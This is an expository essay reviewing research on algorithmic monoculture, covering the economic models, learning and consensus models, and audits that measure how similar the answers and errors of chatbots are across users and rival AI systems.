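Slightly better public information increases this distance only if (1 − c)(2c − 1)β is greater than α. Since (1 − c)(2c − 1) is never more than one-eighth, this requires private information to be over eight times as precise as public information. Svensson also pointed out that if public and private information are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it for every value of c below 1.

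For instance, suppose c is 0.75 and each private signal has a precision of 16. Without a public signal, the average squared distance is 0.0625. Adding a public signal with a precision of 1 raises it to 0.08, while adding one as precise as the private signals lowers it to 0.0425.

Morris, Shin and Tong replied to Svensson in a paper also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. They called his comment an important contribution, presented the 2002 result as showing what can happen in principle, and credited him with opening the debate on how much it matters in practice. James and Lawler (2007) then strengthened the original conclusion by changing the model. They found that if a central bank can also act directly on what it knows, publishing the information is always undesirable. This result doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because an operator can usually help its users only by telling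 them things.

Morris and Shin's warning applies to AI advice when people want to act alike and the adviser knows much less than they do. Local traders who ask a general chatbot about their own market might be an example, but only if they know that the other traders are asking it too. Chatbot conversations are private, and someone who thinks the answer was given only to them has no reason to use it to predict what others will do. The problem could therefore grow as people realise that their competitors get the same answers.

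### The case that monoculture does little harm

Hedden and Raghavan begin their defence of monoculture by answering the complaint that one bad score shuts a person out everywhere. If 100 people apply to 90 firms that each hire one person, ten people go without a job under any system. Under monoculture, the runner-up at the first firm tops the list at the next, but under polyculture, someone ranked second by all 90 algorithms can end up without a job because each firm may have a different favourite.

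This argument holds only if the number of jobs is fixed. If each firm hired everyone above a set score, more people would find work under polyculture, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that this amounts to assuming more jobs. They accept that firms competing for the same candidates might leave some posts unfilled.

A fixed total doesn't determine who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every available algorithm ranked all the members of some group last, monoculture would be certain to shut out a whole group. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) shows that a group can lose out without any such bias. If one group's scores agree more closely from college to college, its members are more likely to end up with no place. This can happen even if each college's own ranking treats the groups equally, so checking each college separately would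 not reveal the inequality. A student from this group who scores badly at one college is likely to score badly at the next, while a rejected student from the other group gets something like a fresh chance. Higher correlation does lower the cutoffs, so more people in every group get their first choice.

Hedden and Raghavan object that the models give polyculture an unrealistic advantage in accuracy by assuming its errors are independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Algorithms train on overlapping data and process the same CVs. So r in the variance formula is above zero in any real polyculture, and the benefit of adding judges levels off early.

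Letting firms choose whether to share a ranking may also limit the damage. Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must share a ranking with one in which none does. If firms can choose, some will seek independent information when it is valuable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* proves that the best possible set of choices is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms settle on.

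The proof compares the people hired under the two sets of choices. Some of the people hired in the best case were hired earlier by another firm in the actual case, so their value still counts toward the actual total. If they make up at least half of the best total, the actual total must be at least half of the best total too. If they don't, more than half of the best total was still available to firms that switched to a different source of advice. Since no firm wants to switch, the actual total must already be at least that large.

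A bound of two still allows half the value to be lost, and the proof includes an example that comes close to this. Hedden and Raghavan expect much smaller losses outside contrived cases, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. The bound also requires that no hire be worth less than nothing, which rules out Kleinberg and Raghavan's worst cases, and that each source of advice be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A mild bias weakens the bound gradually. If the right order can be as little as 90% as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises from 2 to about 2.2, and at 50% it is 5. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

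Hedden and Raghavan's most constructive answer is the ensemble, one system that combines the judgements of several different ones. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture all firms shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, while under polyculture each firm had its own. The ensemble gave every firm the average of the polyculture's estimates for each candidate.

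They ran one version in which firms took turns hiring one person each, and another in which each firm had ten jobs and candidates had random preferences among the firms. They scored each system from 0 (it hired the worst candidates) to 1 (it hired the best) and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs. In both versions, the ensemble scored highest at every number of firms they tried. Polyculture scored slightly lower, and ordinary monoculture somewhat lower than that.

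The design probably favours the ensemble, because the estimates it averages have independent errors. Averaging ten such estimates cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would never fall below half that of a single estimate, however many were averaged. The design may also understate the gap between polyculture and ordinary monoculture, because each estimate has a correlation of about 0.89 with the candidate's true value, and few real hiring assessments can be that accurate.

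Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are always practical, because combining every hiring manager's judgement means consulting them all, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. An ensemble also leaves everyone relying on one answer. If the town's adviser became right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the majority would be wrong only one time in a hundred, but everyone who followed the adviser would still be wrong together. An ensemble doesn't reduce the influence of whoever runs it, either. Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may instead be that it explores too few options, but that is a problem of learning over time.

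### From hiring to personal advice

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox depends on scarcity, which is usually absent from personal advice. If both firms in the three-candidate example could hire the same person, each would get 7.39 on average with the algorithm and 7.14 with its recruiters, and neither firm's choice would affect the other. People choosing a diet are in much the same position. If the shared adviser is more accurate than they are, they do better on average by following it. The factor-of-two bound is then irrelevant, because there is no such loss to limit.

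The reassurance about exclusion doesn't hold here either. If a chatbot recommends a newer drug and never mentions an older, cheaper one, the newer drug won't run out and force patients to switch. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people where choices aren't exclusive, but they expect competition to restore some variety. Drug companies can't all patent the same compound, for example, and people who publish AI-generated content want it to stand out. Patients don't compete in this way, because they gain nothing from having an unusual treatment.

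Their point about correlated mistakes applies fully here. Before chatbots, people read the same newspapers and asked relatives who shared their misconceptions. A shared adviser should therefore be compared with a crowd whose errors are already partly correlated, not with the town's independent voters.

Ensembles can also be used for personal advice, and they are easier to build there than in hiring because a user can put one question to several systems within minutes. How much this helps depends on how correlated the systems' errors are. It also works better for questions whose answers can be averaged, such as the value of a house, than for questions about which career plan to follow.

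When people ask an AI how to get something scarce, such as a university place, it advises the applicants rather than the firms or colleges. Peng and Garg's models assume that applicants know exactly which firms they prefer, and the first of their papers leaves the effect of noisy applicant preferences to future work. If one chatbot persuaded most school-leavers that the same five universities suited them best, the admission cutoffs there would rise, and many applicants would miss out on places they wanted only because of its advice.

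## Models of learning when everyone follows the same advice

A school-leaver who follows a chatbot's advice on which university to attend learns what that university is like, but not the others. Later advice depends on what earlier students learned. A shared adviser can therefore affect what a society knows in ten years, as well as how well people choose today. The models of shared error omit the effect on future knowledge because they treat the adviser's accuracy as fixed.

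### When nobody tries the alternative

Computer scientists study this problem with "multi-armed bandits", named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout of the machine they choose. The player can exploit what they know by playing the machine with the best record, or explore by trying another.

Hedden and Raghavan use a version with two options. These could be two exercises for back pain, one of which helps 60% of people and the other 50%, though nobody knows these rates. A few people have already tried each exercise, and everybody can see their results. New people arrive one at a time, and each picks the exercise with the better average in the results they can see. In a monoculture everyone sees all the earlier results, while in a polyculture people are split into k groups and see only the starting results and those from their own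 group.

Suppose each exercise has been tried once, and the better one failed while the worse one worked. The chance of this is 20%. The better exercise now has an average of zero, and the worse one's average will always stay above zero because it has worked once. So everyone picks the worse exercise from then on, and nobody finds out that the other is better.

Hedden and Raghavan count it as a failure if an observer who could see all the records still wouldn't rate the better option higher. They prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely to fail than a polyculture. Each group that shares a record eventually settles on one option for good. A monoculture is a single group, so if a group settles on the worse option with probability p, the monoculture fails with probability p. In a polyculture, if some groups settle on each option, the combined records contain ever more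 evidence about both, and the observer eventually rates the better one higher. The polyculture can fail in the long run only if all k groups settle on the worse option, which has probability pᵏ. If p is 20% and there are three groups, this is 0.8%.

The value of p depends on the starting results, which every group shares. In the back-pain example p is 100%, so extra groups would not help. But in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations over 1,000 rounds, having more groups reduced the failure rate for every size of starting sample they tried.

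The theorem describes what an observer who sees everything could learn, not what people choose. In the long run each group has the same chance of settling on the worse exercise, so the average person does no better in a polyculture. People benefit only if somebody compares the groups' records and publishes the result. Medical researchers might do this for back pain, but it is less likely for career advice.

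Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons the problem may be milder in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some lower-rated results to learn about them. A single algorithm can explore well if it gives a bonus to options it has little evidence about. In data from a Fortune 500 company, an algorithm of this kind chose a more diverse set of job candidates than algorithms that picked only the highest-rated. But nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform future customers.

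Differences in taste also help, because some people will choose the less popular option anyway. Even a small share of people who ignore the advice, or who enjoy taking risks, can produce enough evidence for everybody. Plenty of chatbot users don't follow the advice they get, which should help, but only if they try an alternative and the chatbot learns the result. Someone who ignores a recommended exercise may do no exercise at all, which gives no evidence about the alternative, and people probably don't often go back to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out.

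Hedden and Raghavan also simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, where scarcity forces firms to try different people. Polyculture still produced better hires than ordinary monoculture, and an observer could learn more from them. An ensemble that pooled the polyculture's starting information made even better hires. The two-option theorem assumes no scarcity, so it fits most personal advice more closely than it fits hiring.

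### One adviser's share of a consensus

People also learn from each other's opinions. In the DeGroot model, everyone starts with an estimate and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. Under mild conditions they reach a consensus, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's weight in that average measures their influence.

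Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when a crowd like this ends up close to the truth. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises Golub and Jackson's condition as sufficiently diffuse influence. More exactly, the weight of the most influential member must shrink to zero as the group grows. If the starting errors are independent and each has variance s², the variance of the consensus error is s² times the sum of the squared weights. Since the weights add up to one, this sum lies between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself, so the error vanishes as the group grows if and only if the largest weight shrinks to zero.

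A shared adviser can break this condition. Suppose people give the adviser's view a weight of w each round, and the adviser gives their average view a weight of v. If P is the average view and A is the adviser's, then after one round:

P becomes (1 − w)P + wA

A becomes (1 − v)A + vP

Each round leaves vP + wA unchanged, so once everyone agrees, the consensus is (vP + wA)/(w + v), where P and A are the starting values. The adviser's share of the consensus is w/(w + v), however many people there are.

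If w and v are both 0.05, the adviser has half the influence on the final estimate. People share the other half, so in a population of a million each person's share averages one two-millionth. If people's estimates of a house's value average the true £300,000 and the adviser starts at £320,000, they all end up estimating £310,000. If the adviser takes in people's views ten times more slowly, its share of the influence rises to 91%.

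This calculation assumes fixed weights. If people noticed the adviser's mistakes early and gave it a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05, its share of the influence would fall from 50% to 17%. The calculation also assumes a single adviser. Ten advisers who split the same total weight would together still have half the influence, but only 5% each. The typical error in the consensus would fall by about two-thirds if their errors were independent, but not at all if they all made the same errors.

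The assumption that no new evidence arrives matters most. Suppose people also give a weight of 0.01 each round to actual sale prices, which are right on average. The consensus then reaches the truth, but the error takes about 146 rounds to halve, compared with 69 without an adviser. If the adviser never updates its view, the error in people's estimates settles permanently at five-sixths of the adviser's error. So it can be useful for an adviser to learn from its users, who can pass on evidence that corrects it.

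### Whose views the AI learns from

In Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' model, the AI starts with no opinion of its own. It takes a weighted average of people's views and feeds the result back to them, so it does harm only when it gives some people's views too much weight.

In one model, the population is divided into a majority and a minority, and members of each group talk mostly to each other. Even without AI, the majority has more influence than its size justifies, because its members rarely hear from the minority. A majority twice the size of the minority has two-thirds of the influence when the groups mix freely, which is its fair share, and nearly four-fifths when they hardly mix. An AI that gives the majority's views more than four-fifths of the weight in training always makes the consensus worse. Giving the minority extra weight can help when the groups are moderately separate, but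 it overcorrects when they mix freely and also fails when they hardly talk.

The AI's developers are unlikely to know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI. The main theorem shows that if the AI updates slowly enough, a range of training weights improves the consensus across all the conditions considered. If it updates too quickly, there is practically no such range, because the AI takes in views that it has just shaped. The proof covers only strongly divided societies, though Acemoglu and colleagues say this condition simplifies the analysis and isn't strictly necessary.

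Faster updating helps to correct the adviser's own mistakes, but it also makes the adviser copy an imbalance between groups of people more closely. The error here comes from such an imbalance. This is why the result differs from the house-price example, where the error came from the adviser and an adviser that updated faster had less influence.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, each specialising in a topic. The local AIs always improve on having no AI, and replacing them with a global one makes people's beliefs worse on at least one topic. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that each local AI learns only from the group with first-hand information about its topic, and that this group trusts it more than the other group does. A specialist chatbot trained on poorly informed people would not have this advantage.

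### When people's AI-shaped views become training data

Developers train language models on what people write and on which replies people prefer. If people pick up a view from a chatbot and later express it, the next model can learn it as an ordinary human opinion. That model may then pass the view on to more people.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models get worse because developers repeatedly train them on AI-generated text. Developers can limit model collapse by keeping older text, filtering out AI-generated material or paying people to write something new. These measures do not make people's views independent of AI again. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that renting is better than buying, and they write an essay on the subject, a filter for AI-generated text would not remove it because a person wrote it.

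Some evidence supports the first half of the loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words associated with language models have become more common in academic writing and podcasts. They point out that this is evidence of influence on language, not on decisions.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how feedback between people and an AI could entrench a false belief. One AI and a group of people estimate the same unknown quantity, and each receives a new, noisy observation every round. People combine their own evidence with the AI's estimate, and the AI combines its evidence with theirs. Both treat what they get from the other as independent evidence, so people count their own earlier observations again when the AI's estimate reflects them.

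The people give the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each person's a weight of λ₁. With n people, each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by a factor of nλ₁λ₂. If this factor is less than one, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than one, recycled confidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence grows steadily, and the group almost certainly never settles on the exact truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 push the factor above one. Qiu and colleagues note that larger groups may not cross this threshold as easily as the formula suggests, because people tend to trust each member less as a group grows.

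The theorem doesn't specify the size of the error in the final belief, which can be very small. Suppose 100 people and an AI estimate the cost of a roof repair, each observation is typically wrong by £1,000, and both weights are 0.11. Under the model's equations, the group's final estimate is typically wrong by only about £28, because it averages many people's early observations. The error grows if those observations share a bias or if people trust the AI much more. A later change in the truth is a bigger danger. If repair costs doubled, the group's estimate would barely change, because the recycled evidence would outweigh anything new.

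Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Another copy of the model acted as an expert and summarised everyone's views. The artificial people debated four topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. Some convergence was likely, since the artificial people were told to consult the expert and had no outside evidence. The move to an extreme is more surprising, because simple averaging wouldn't produce it. But it could reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's leanings, so it is weak evidence about real people.

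Their evidence from real users comes from 837,989 chatbot conversations that 167,062 people had over a year, collected in the public WildChat dataset. They arranged the ideas from these conversations in a tree and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas were. They treated a loss of diversity as an early sign of lock-in, as Peterson's work on knowledge collapse had suggested. The main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion.

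Diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer model version, although one of these changes was unclear on other measures of diversity. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

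Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure why diversity fell. A new version of a chatbot can change what people use it for even if its training data contains no opinions shaped by AI, so the timing of the falls can't show that the loop caused them.

### When people stop finding things out

A shared adviser could also reduce what a society knows by giving people less reason to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. Their model has two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and personal knowledge, such as how much risk they can afford. In the model, personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

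People gain both kinds of knowledge by studying, and a little of what each person learns adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Nobody is rewarded for this contribution, so people study only as much as benefits them personally. When an AI provides accurate personal advice, people make better decisions at first but study less, and general knowledge shrinks because it goes out of date faster than they add to it. Under mild technical conditions, people's long-run welfare falls once the AI's accuracy passes a certain point.

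A small stock can shrink to nothing if people's effort responds strongly enough to changes in the reward for studying. The elasticity of effort, ε, measures this response. When the stock X is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X². The reward is proportional to the square root of X, so people's actual effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, actual effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, and a small stock disappears. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about 34%.

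*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity. If it is below 4, greater accuracy still reduces the stock of general knowledge, but the stock recovers from any low level as long as the AI's accuracy stays limited. The paper also challenges the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that some general knowledge would then survive a collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. She argues that including grandparents, who can pass on what they know, would change the collapse results.

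The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to people asking AI instead. They report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for subjects that ChatGPT covers well. This fits the model's prediction that people will contribute less to shared knowledge, but it doesn't show that programmers know less, since they may still be learning without posting what they learn.

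Sharing more human knowledge always raises welfare in this model, whereas a shared record can slow learning in Hedden and Raghavan's bandit model. In the knowledge model, everyone who studies adds evidence about the same general facts, so sharing can't leave any of them unexplored. In the bandit model, the shared record steers everyone towards the same option, so nobody gathers more evidence about the other one. Sharing people's findings widely would therefore help, as long as some people keep trying different things.

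### How to test for the training-data loop

A test would have to follow one particular opinion through the whole loop, because a fall in diversity alone could have other causes, such as a popular film or an election that gets people talking about the same things. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments with their users, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

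For example, a company could pick two equally good ways to learn a language and have its chatbot slightly favour one of them when advising a random half of its users. Months later, researchers would ask both halves to write essays about language learning without AI help, and then train one new model on each set of essays. The loop would exist if the users who got the slanted advice still favoured the recommended method and the model trained on their essays favoured it more than the other model did. Repeating the process with new users would show whether the preference grows or fades with each generation of models. If it faded, the loop would exist but be too weak to lock in a belief.

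## Audits of whether AI systems give everyone the same answer

Mathematical models of shared advice are based on the assumption that everyone who consults an adviser gets much the same reply. Researchers can check this with an audit, putting the same questions to AI systems many times and comparing the answers. Some audits test whether one system gives the same answer each time, and others test whether systems from rival companies agree. Even if ChatGPT gives everyone the same answer, people can quickly get a second opinion from Gemini or Claude, though it is worth much less if all three systems tend to agree.

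### How much one system repeats itself

Wright, Masud and colleagues (*What and Whose Knowledge?*, 2025) measured how many different claims a language model makes about a topic when people ask about it in different ways. They tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics ranging from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Every model answered 200 differently worded requests on each topic, such as a request for an essay. Another language model split the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million claims, and software then grouped claims that imply each other.

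The team scored the results with a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat. If pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i, the score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that made four different claims equally often would score 4. If one claim made up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the model would score about 2.6. A more varied source keeps producing new claims for longer, so samples of equal size would understate how much more varied it is. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples until each captured roughly the same estimated share of its source's claims.

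GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, so GPT-5 scored about 16% lower than Google. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mixes up the two percentages and puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google. The Google sample captured too little of the web for the trimming to work fully, so the real gap is probably wider and the "at least" is fair.

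GPT-5 is also a better-than-average example. The average model scored about 940 (roughly 30% of Google's score) when it relied on its training, and about 1,600 (roughly 50%) when it could draw on web pages.

Newer models were generally more varied than older ones, except in the Qwen family, and the largest increases were in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. This goes against the fear that models are already getting narrower as opinions shaped by AI enter their training data, although the audit doesn't test that mechanism. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

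Google offers more variety than a chatbot, but a group of people using Google won't necessarily end up with more varied information than a group using a chatbot, because hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic. If everybody read only the top result, they would all see the same claims, whereas 200 people asking GPT-5 in their own words would get 200 somewhat different replies. Some of the web's extra claims may also be false or trivial, and Wright and colleagues accept that variety should be weighed alongside accuracy and relevance.

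A high score also doesn't rule out a shared slant. For eight countries, the team compared the models' claims about local people and events with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five countries and the local version significantly more for none. The models answered in English, so this may not hold for people who ask in their own language. But an English speaker could get dozens of differently worded accounts of a foreign war that all leave out what local historians consider most important.

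Wright and colleagues deliberately varied the wording of each request, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) kept it fixed in *Artificial Hivemind*, which is closer to testing whether two people who type the same thing get the same reply. They took 100 open-ended requests based on ones that real people had sent to chatbots, and collected 50 replies to each from every model they tested, using settings that allowed a good deal of randomness. Software then turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, giving a similarity score close to 0 for unrelated texts and close to 1 for nearly identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8.

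A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired replies to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to the same request would score higher than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked instead at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

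This weakens the finding but doesn't remove it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale, which concedes much of the point.

### Whether rival systems agree

Jiang and colleagues also compared 25 models with each other and found that the average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A score of 0.71 is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for replies with different ideas, so it shows little agreement beyond a shared topic. Scores near the top of the range are stronger evidence of agreement. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range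 of phone cases. The most striking match in the paper, an identical nine-word motto, came from two Qwen models, so it isn't evidence that models from rival companies agree.

The best-known example in Jiang and colleagues' paper is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the replies formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 replies from 43 of the models in the original study. The river appeared in 90% of the replies and weaving in 3%. In 750 replies from 15 other models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in about 80%.

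Schaeffer and colleagues present this as evidence against describing the replies as two groups, but they don't dispute that the replies are concentrated. If the concern is uniform answers, one dominant metaphor is worse than two. Of the 617 replies from the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so two people who each got one of these replies at random would both get the river about 72% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

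People might choose the river just as often. It has been a common metaphor since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues didn't ask people to answer the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers but didn't use them as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett which found that, on creative tasks, language models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

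It does little harm if every chatbot suggests the same metaphor, but a shared mistake about a drug dose could do serious harm. Kim and colleagues therefore studied multiple-choice questions with known answers. Using two public sets of test results, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Test results | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models guessed at random |
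|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues studied the hypothesis that systems built from the same components tend to produce the same outputs. Kim and colleagues later found support for it: models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. But accuracy mattered more. In the HELM results, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

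The best chatbots make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more likely to match, so checking one against another is less likely to expose an error. Part of this pattern may come from the test questions. Some wrong answers tempt almost everyone, including people. And if a question's official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count them all as wrong. That would affect accurate models most, because they make few other errors.

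Brand names don't reliably show which AI systems are independent. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A user who consulted both would reasonably have thought they were getting two independent opinions.

These agreement rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the correlation r in the formula for averaging errors. Another of Kim and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring r. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and measured how far each rating was from a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these gaps was about 0.65. If r is 0.65, averaging ten models' ratings would reduce the typical error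 by only about 17%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent.

The real benefit is probably larger than 17%. Judging a CV is subjective, and an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction, which raises the measured correlation. Using different models also helped many applicants get interviews in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all firms had used one model, three-quarters of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got none. That share would have been close to zero if the firms' choices had been unrelated.

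### Everyday questions

Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, summarises a test by Cody Collier that comes closer to the advice people ask for than metaphors and exam questions do. Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. When he asked which book would change his life, 73% of answers named *Man's Search for Meaning*. When he asked what to study, 90% recommended computer science. When he asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named anything named an index fund, which buys a whole market instead of picking shares.

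This is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. Neely reports that an independent recount of Collier's data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern.

Agreement on the index fund is the least worrying of the three because it may be good advice. Many human advisers would recommend the same thing to someone who gave no other details. Agreement on computer science is more worrying because the graduates will compete with each other for jobs. The recommendation also doesn't account for what the student is good at, though Collier's question didn't include that information.

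Real users usually reveal more about themselves. Collier's questions included no memory of earlier conversations and none of the standing instructions that operators add to their chatbots. A school-leaver might mention that she loves biology and hates sitting at a desk, and the chatbot may have a record from an earlier conversation that she failed maths. Collier found that specific details about a person's situation change the answer, so the 90% figure is probably too high for real conversations about what to study. It may be about right for people who type one short question and take the first reply.

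Asking for something less obvious is a weaker remedy. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they mostly moved to the same second answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar when they used more adventurous prompts to ask for metaphors, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest of these prompts, the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. People who all use the same prompt to get original advice may therefore still get the same advice as each other. Collier had more success giving the model a random number to choose with, a version of Levitt's coin.

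None of these audits can separate harmful agreement from agreement on the right answer. A study could do that by writing several hundred realistic cases, each with a different person's age, grades, savings and worries, and giving them to both chatbots and human experts. If the experts recommended many different careers and the chatbots kept recommending computer science, the chatbots would be too uniform. If the experts also agreed, uniformity would be much less of a concern. Cases where the experts agreed and the chatbots didn't would point to ordinary mistakes.

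Even an audit like this would end with the reply, so it couldn't show what people did with the advice.

### When AI systems make the choice themselves

When people let an AI system act for them, it carries out its own choice, so nobody has to decide whether to follow its advice. Researchers can study this in games and simulated markets. These studies show what happens when similar systems are in a situation where similarity is a disadvantage, but they don't measure how often people follow advice.

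*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons AI systems might act alike. They may start with the same tendencies, or they may be responding to a reward for matching each other. To separate the two, the team had language models and people play coordination games, including some in which players earned more by choosing differently. People varied their choices more when the game rewarded it. The models remained about as similar as they had been at the start, according to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026).

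Two drivers face this kind of game when both know that the side street will be crowded. If their AI systems reason in the same way, each may avoid the side street because it expects the other to take it, and both drivers will end up on the main road. Telling each system to differ from the others isn't enough if they all respond to that instruction in the same way.

Ezaki and colleagues studied a market with more feedback. They simulated 50 firms, each with one load to send every day for 30 days, and 20 haulage companies that could carry the loads. A language model chose hauliers for each firm, using a list of their prices, customer ratings, capacities and specialities. Each haulier had a daily limit, and if a firm's first choice was full, its load went to its second choice and then its third. Hauliers that had to turn work away raised their prices.

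The firms had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, but on the first day the three most popular hauliers received 79% of first choices on average. In one simulated market, the systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same haulier, which was both cheap and reliable. Choosing it was reasonable for any one firm, but it couldn't carry every firm's goods.

By the end of the month, the three most popular hauliers' share of recent first choices had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if the firms had chosen at random. In the market that Ezaki and colleagues followed most closely, the original favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12%. When the researchers slowed the price rises to find the cause, the favourite lost business more slowly but ended up with about the same share. So the limits on capacity forced the firms to spread out, while rising prices determined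 how quickly they did it. As the firms spread out, the average price they paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units.

Mixing systems from the three companies made little difference. The top three hauliers' final share was 41%, compared with 46% in a larger set of runs without mixing, and there were so few mixed runs that the difference could be chance. Showing the systems each haulier's remaining capacity lowered the share to 29% and roughly doubled the firms' gains. This information gave the systems a reason to choose differently as a haulier filled up, despite their similar preferences.

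This suggests that shared advice about scarce things will partly correct itself, though not without some harm. If a chatbot sends everyone to the same dentist, the dentist's diary fills up and the rest must go elsewhere. Advice about diets isn't corrected this way, because nothing is scarce. The simulated market probably makes recovering from a bad choice look too easy, since a firm could try again the next day and someone who has spent three years on a degree can't.

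The evidence on research methods is more encouraging. An earlier project gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. The teams made very different choices about which countries to include and how to analyse them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to two AI systems that write and run their own code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each did the task 20 times from scratch.

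Neither Claude Code nor Codex settled on a single method. Claude Code ran an average of 53 analyses per attempt, Codex ran 18, and a sample of 20 human teams ran about 16. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it.

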